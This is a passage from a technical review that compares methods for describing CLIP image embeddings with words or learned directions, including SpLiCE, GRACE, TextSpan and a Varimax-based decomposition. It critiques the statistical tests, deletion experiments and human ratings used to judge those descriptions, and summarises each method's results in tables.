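The new word can enter the description without matching the target exactly. With "dog" and "grass" alone, the fit leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0.2). A new word with embedding $u$ gets a positive weight whenever its dot product with the remainder is greater than $\lambda$, which here means $u_1 + u_2 > 1$. Every vector of length 1 between "dog" and "grass" meets this condition. The same rule holds in 512 dimensions. The words already in a SpLiCE description all have a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the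 remainder, so any new word with a larger dot product will enter the description.

The fit also depends only on the vectors. If CLIP's text encoder mapped "typewriter" to (0.8, 0.6), SpLiCE would describe the photograph as a typewriter, and the objective would still be 0.36.

Peirone and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary matters for GRACE's agreement with people's similarity ratings of videos.

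| Vocabulary | Entries | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from video captions | 2,139 | 0.563 |
| Reduced, keeping 90% of the variation | 343 | 0.514 |
| Reduced, keeping 50% of the variation | 79 | 0.421 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.523 |

The claim that the vocabulary can shrink a lot without significant loss fits the 343-entry version better than the 79-entry one. The list that the language model GPT-5.4 wrote without access to the captions did almost as well as the full vocabulary. On a task of choosing the right video clip for a text, the GPT-5.4 list reached 80.3% and the full vocabulary reached 82.1%.

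Stable scores are useful for searching or classifying videos, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know which concepts CLIP uses, because several different descriptions pass the same test. Bhalla and colleagues also compared only scores when they replaced SpLiCE's LAION vocabulary with one from MS-COCO captions. It would be more informative to describe the same images with both vocabularies and measure how similar the resulting word lists are in meaning.

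### A statistical test for structure in CLIP's embeddings

A method that always returns a list of words will return one even for noise, so Zhao and colleagues (2025) test whether a set of embeddings has any structure to describe. They reason that a concept makes some directions differ from others. In a cloud of random points, every direction looks the same, so rotating the points changes nothing important.

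They stack the image embeddings as the rows of a matrix $A$ and compute its singular value decomposition, $A = UDV^{\top}$. Each row of $U$ gives one image's position along the main directions of variation, rescaled so that no direction stands out just because the embeddings vary a lot along it. They drop the first column, which mostly reflects the average embedding. The test then has three steps:

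1. Compute a statistic that is large when the columns of $U$ have an unusual shape.
2. Rotate each image's row by its own random rotation, which keeps the row's length but scrambles its direction, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times.
3. Compare the original statistic with the scrambled ones. The p-value estimates how often scrambled data would give a value at least as large.

One of their two statistics is the average size of the columns' kurtosis,

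$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2])^2} - 3$$

which is 0 for a bell curve and large when most values are near the average and a few are far from it. For a column that is 1 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, it is about 5.1. A concept that appears in only a few images would produce this pattern. The other statistic uses the Varimax objective, which measures how concentrated the values are after the best possible rotation.

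For ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the range of the scrambled data. For images of random pixels, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.81, and for random vectors that had never passed through CLIP they were 0.55 and 0.60. (The paper's main text gives the model as ViT-L/14, while its appendix gives ViT-B/32.)

The controls show that the test doesn't find structure in pure noise. But it is easy to show that ImageNet embeddings aren't directionless noise. ImageNet has 50 validation images in each of 1,000 classes, and even an untrained encoder might pass by mapping similar photographs to similar vectors. Running the test on an untrained encoder would show how much of the result depends on what CLIP learned. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't handle structured noise.

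### The decomposition that goes with the test

The same paper decomposes the embeddings into learned directions. After rescaling the data, it computes the singular value decomposition, keeps $k$ directions and finds the rotation $R$ that maximizes the Varimax objective. The result is

$$\hat{Z} = UDR, \qquad \hat{Y} = VR$$

where the columns of $\hat{Y}$ are the concept directions and each row of $\hat{Z}$ says how much of each concept an image contains.

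Suppose two images have the values (1, 1) and (1, −1) along two directions. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees changes these to (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), so each image now involves a single concept. For each direction, the Varimax objective takes the mean fourth power of the images' values and subtracts the square of their mean square. The sum over both directions rises from 0 to 2 after the rotation.

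The method names a direction by listing the texts whose embeddings have the largest values along it. These texts come from the ChatGPT descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues collected for ImageNet's classes. Zhao and colleagues chose one direction by hand. Its images show butterflies on flowers, and its texts include "Close-up of butterfly feeding on a flower". They picked another at random from 50 and describe its images as screws, but its four texts mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. The common theme may be thin rods, and the texts are less precise than the researchers suggest.

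They report a substantially higher cosine similarity to the original embeddings than SpLiCE achieves with comparable numbers of concepts. The rotation can't be the reason, because it cancels out of the reconstruction:

$$\hat{Z}\hat{Y}^{\top} = UDRR^{\top}V^{\top} = UDV^{\top}$$

The reconstruction is therefore exactly as good as an ordinary singular value decomposition's, which finds the $k$ shared directions with the smallest total squared error for its input matrix. The comparison shows how much reconstruction accuracy SpLiCE loses by using only words and nonnegative weights. It doesn't test whether the new directions have better names than SpLiCE's words. Most of an image's values in $\hat{Z}$ may also be small but nonzero, whereas SpLiCE sets nearly all of its weights to exactly zero.

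### Whether the description survives a change of images

Zhao and colleagues prove that the Varimax rotation recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and signs, if each concept's values have heavy tails and are independent of the other concepts' values. This would help with the instability of learned dictionaries. But the concepts that matter most to separate are the least likely to be independent. In a collection where most waterbirds are on water, the values for "waterbird" and "water" rise and fall together, so the theorem doesn't apply. Decomposing two random halves of a collection and comparing the matched directions would show how stable the directions are in practice.

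Testing on a different kind of image is harder. Schmalwasser and colleagues learned directions for colours, shapes and textures from correctly labelled abstract patterns, then used them on generated pictures of single objects. Concept accuracy fell from 98% on the patterns to 77% on the objects. A trained classifier still reached 100% class accuracy, which hid the concept errors, but the correct rule for turning concepts into classes reached only 21%.

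They also estimate the risk without concept labels by training a classifier to tell the two image collections apart using the network's activations. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated difference is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Across pairs of four image collections, this estimate had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors. The correlation may be partly due to comparisons of a collection with itself, where both numbers are near zero.

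Users of TextSpan could make the same estimate for their own images. For example, if a simple classifier easily separates ImageNet photographs from a user's medical scans, descriptions of heads computed on ImageNet may not apply to the scans.

### Whether changing a part changes the named behaviour

One way to test a description is to remove or weaken the component it names, then measure both the behaviour that should change and behaviours that shouldn't. This gives the most direct evidence that the description is right, provided the effect is larger than that of a random edit. On the Waterbirds dataset, editing the heads labelled as encoding location improved CLIP's performance, but random edits to its heads also helped, so only part of the improvement supported the labels.

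Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable and leave them out of their benchmark. They object that nobody knows which replacement value removes a concept without affecting others. In CLIP, for example, setting the location heads to zero helped less on Waterbirds than replacing them with averages. They also object that deletion can create internal vectors that no real image would produce, and a network's response to such vectors may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

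These objections are strongest when a deletion is meant to explain how the unedited model works. If the aim is to make a classifier depend less on backgrounds, what matters is how the edited model behaves. Comparing the deletion with random edits of the same size also helps, because random edits can create unrealistic vectors too.

Zhao and colleagues used their learned directions to remove spurious cues. For Waterbirds, they chose directions whose top texts shared a background but mentioned different birds, and set the values of those directions to zero. Worst-group accuracy was 38.1% for the original embeddings, 39.0% for reconstructions from all 50 directions and 60.7% after the removal. Accuracy barely changed with reconstruction alone, so reconstruction does not explain the improvement. Removing the same number of random directions would be a stricter control.

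The other two results are weaker. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for hair colour was 74.9% with the full reconstruction and 75.1% without the directions for eyeglasses. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. But the average recall per class (the share of each class's images that the classifier recognized) was only 0.006. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 1/182, or about 0.0055. The accuracy gain may therefore come from assigning more images to a few common classes.

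Researchers also disagree about which result of a deletion counts as success. Gordon and colleagues treated a large fall in a class's probability as evidence in favour of SCoCCA. When Peirone and colleagues set one concept's weight to zero for a pair of similar videos, the similarity score barely changed with GRACE but dropped clearly with SpLiCE. They counted this in GRACE's favour, reasoning that the videos still had the same subject, location and objects. Both positions make sense for different questions. A similarity score that depends on many concepts should change little when one is removed, but a description can't show which concepts matter if it stays equally accurate no matter which one is removed.

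### What ratings by people and language models measure

In the user study that favoured SpLiCE's words, Bhalla and colleagues showed people 20 ImageNet images with the six most important concepts from each of two methods. People rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction and informativeness.

The study used only images that the model had classified correctly. A list of the objects in such an image would get good ratings even if it came from a different model. Raters could also penalize an accurate explanation of a mistake. If CLIP classifies a cat as a goose because the word "goose" is written across the photograph, that word belongs in the description, but a person looking at the cat might rate it as irrelevant.

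Agreement with people can even exceed the model's own. On the video task, GRACE's word weights had a correlation of 0.563 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.517 for the original model's scores. Peirone and colleagues conclude that the concepts isolate relevant information and filter out noise. That would make the weights more useful, but it also means that they differ from the representation they are supposed to describe. (The two figures come from different ways of computing similarity, which may account for some of the difference.)

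Asking a language model to rate how well the words in a list fit together measures even less. "Red", "scarlet" and "crimson" form a coherent list even if the head responds to round things. A useful control would pair each head's images with another head's word list and ask for ratings again. If these ratings were as high as those for the correct pairs, the raters would be judging only how well the words fit together. A study could also give people a head's description and two new images, and ask which image produces the larger output along the described direction. Their answers can be checked against the head's actual outputs, so they test the description itself.

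### Results by method

The table gives the main results for each test. A dash means that the test doesn't apply or that the method's main results don't cover it.

| Method | Parts add up | Words rebuild the vector | Same predictions | Better than other words | Named part changes named behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | Yes | – | 72.8% accuracy, down from 75.3% | Yes, against random vectors and common words | Partly: 15 points above random edits on Waterbirds in ViT-L/14, but 5 or 6 in two other models |
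| SITH | Yes, for each head's weights | Partly: similarity up to about 0.7 | Accuracy kept on four datasets, with only the last layer changed | – | Yes for backgrounds, barely for unsafe content |
| Second-order neuron descriptions | No, other routes left out | – | Accuracy close to the original with 128 texts | – | Partly: best at predicting errors for five pairs of classes |
| CompAlign | Yes, before the mapping | – | – | 18.5% of names match, against 1% by chance | Partly: less dependence on backgrounds, but no random control |
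| SpLiCE | – | Barely better than random vectors | 51% agreement on ImageNet | Yes for accuracy | Partly: glasses accuracy falls from 88% to 69% |
| GRACE | – | Doesn't aim for an exact copy | 60% agreement on ImageNet | – | Little change for one pair of videos |
| EZPC | Only for its own score | – | 72% to 93% agreement | – | Top terms matter, but their names are untested |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | Yes, but with learned directions instead of words | 85.5% accuracy on Waterbirds, against 84.8% | – | Partly: worst group rises from 39.0% to 60.7%, without a random control |
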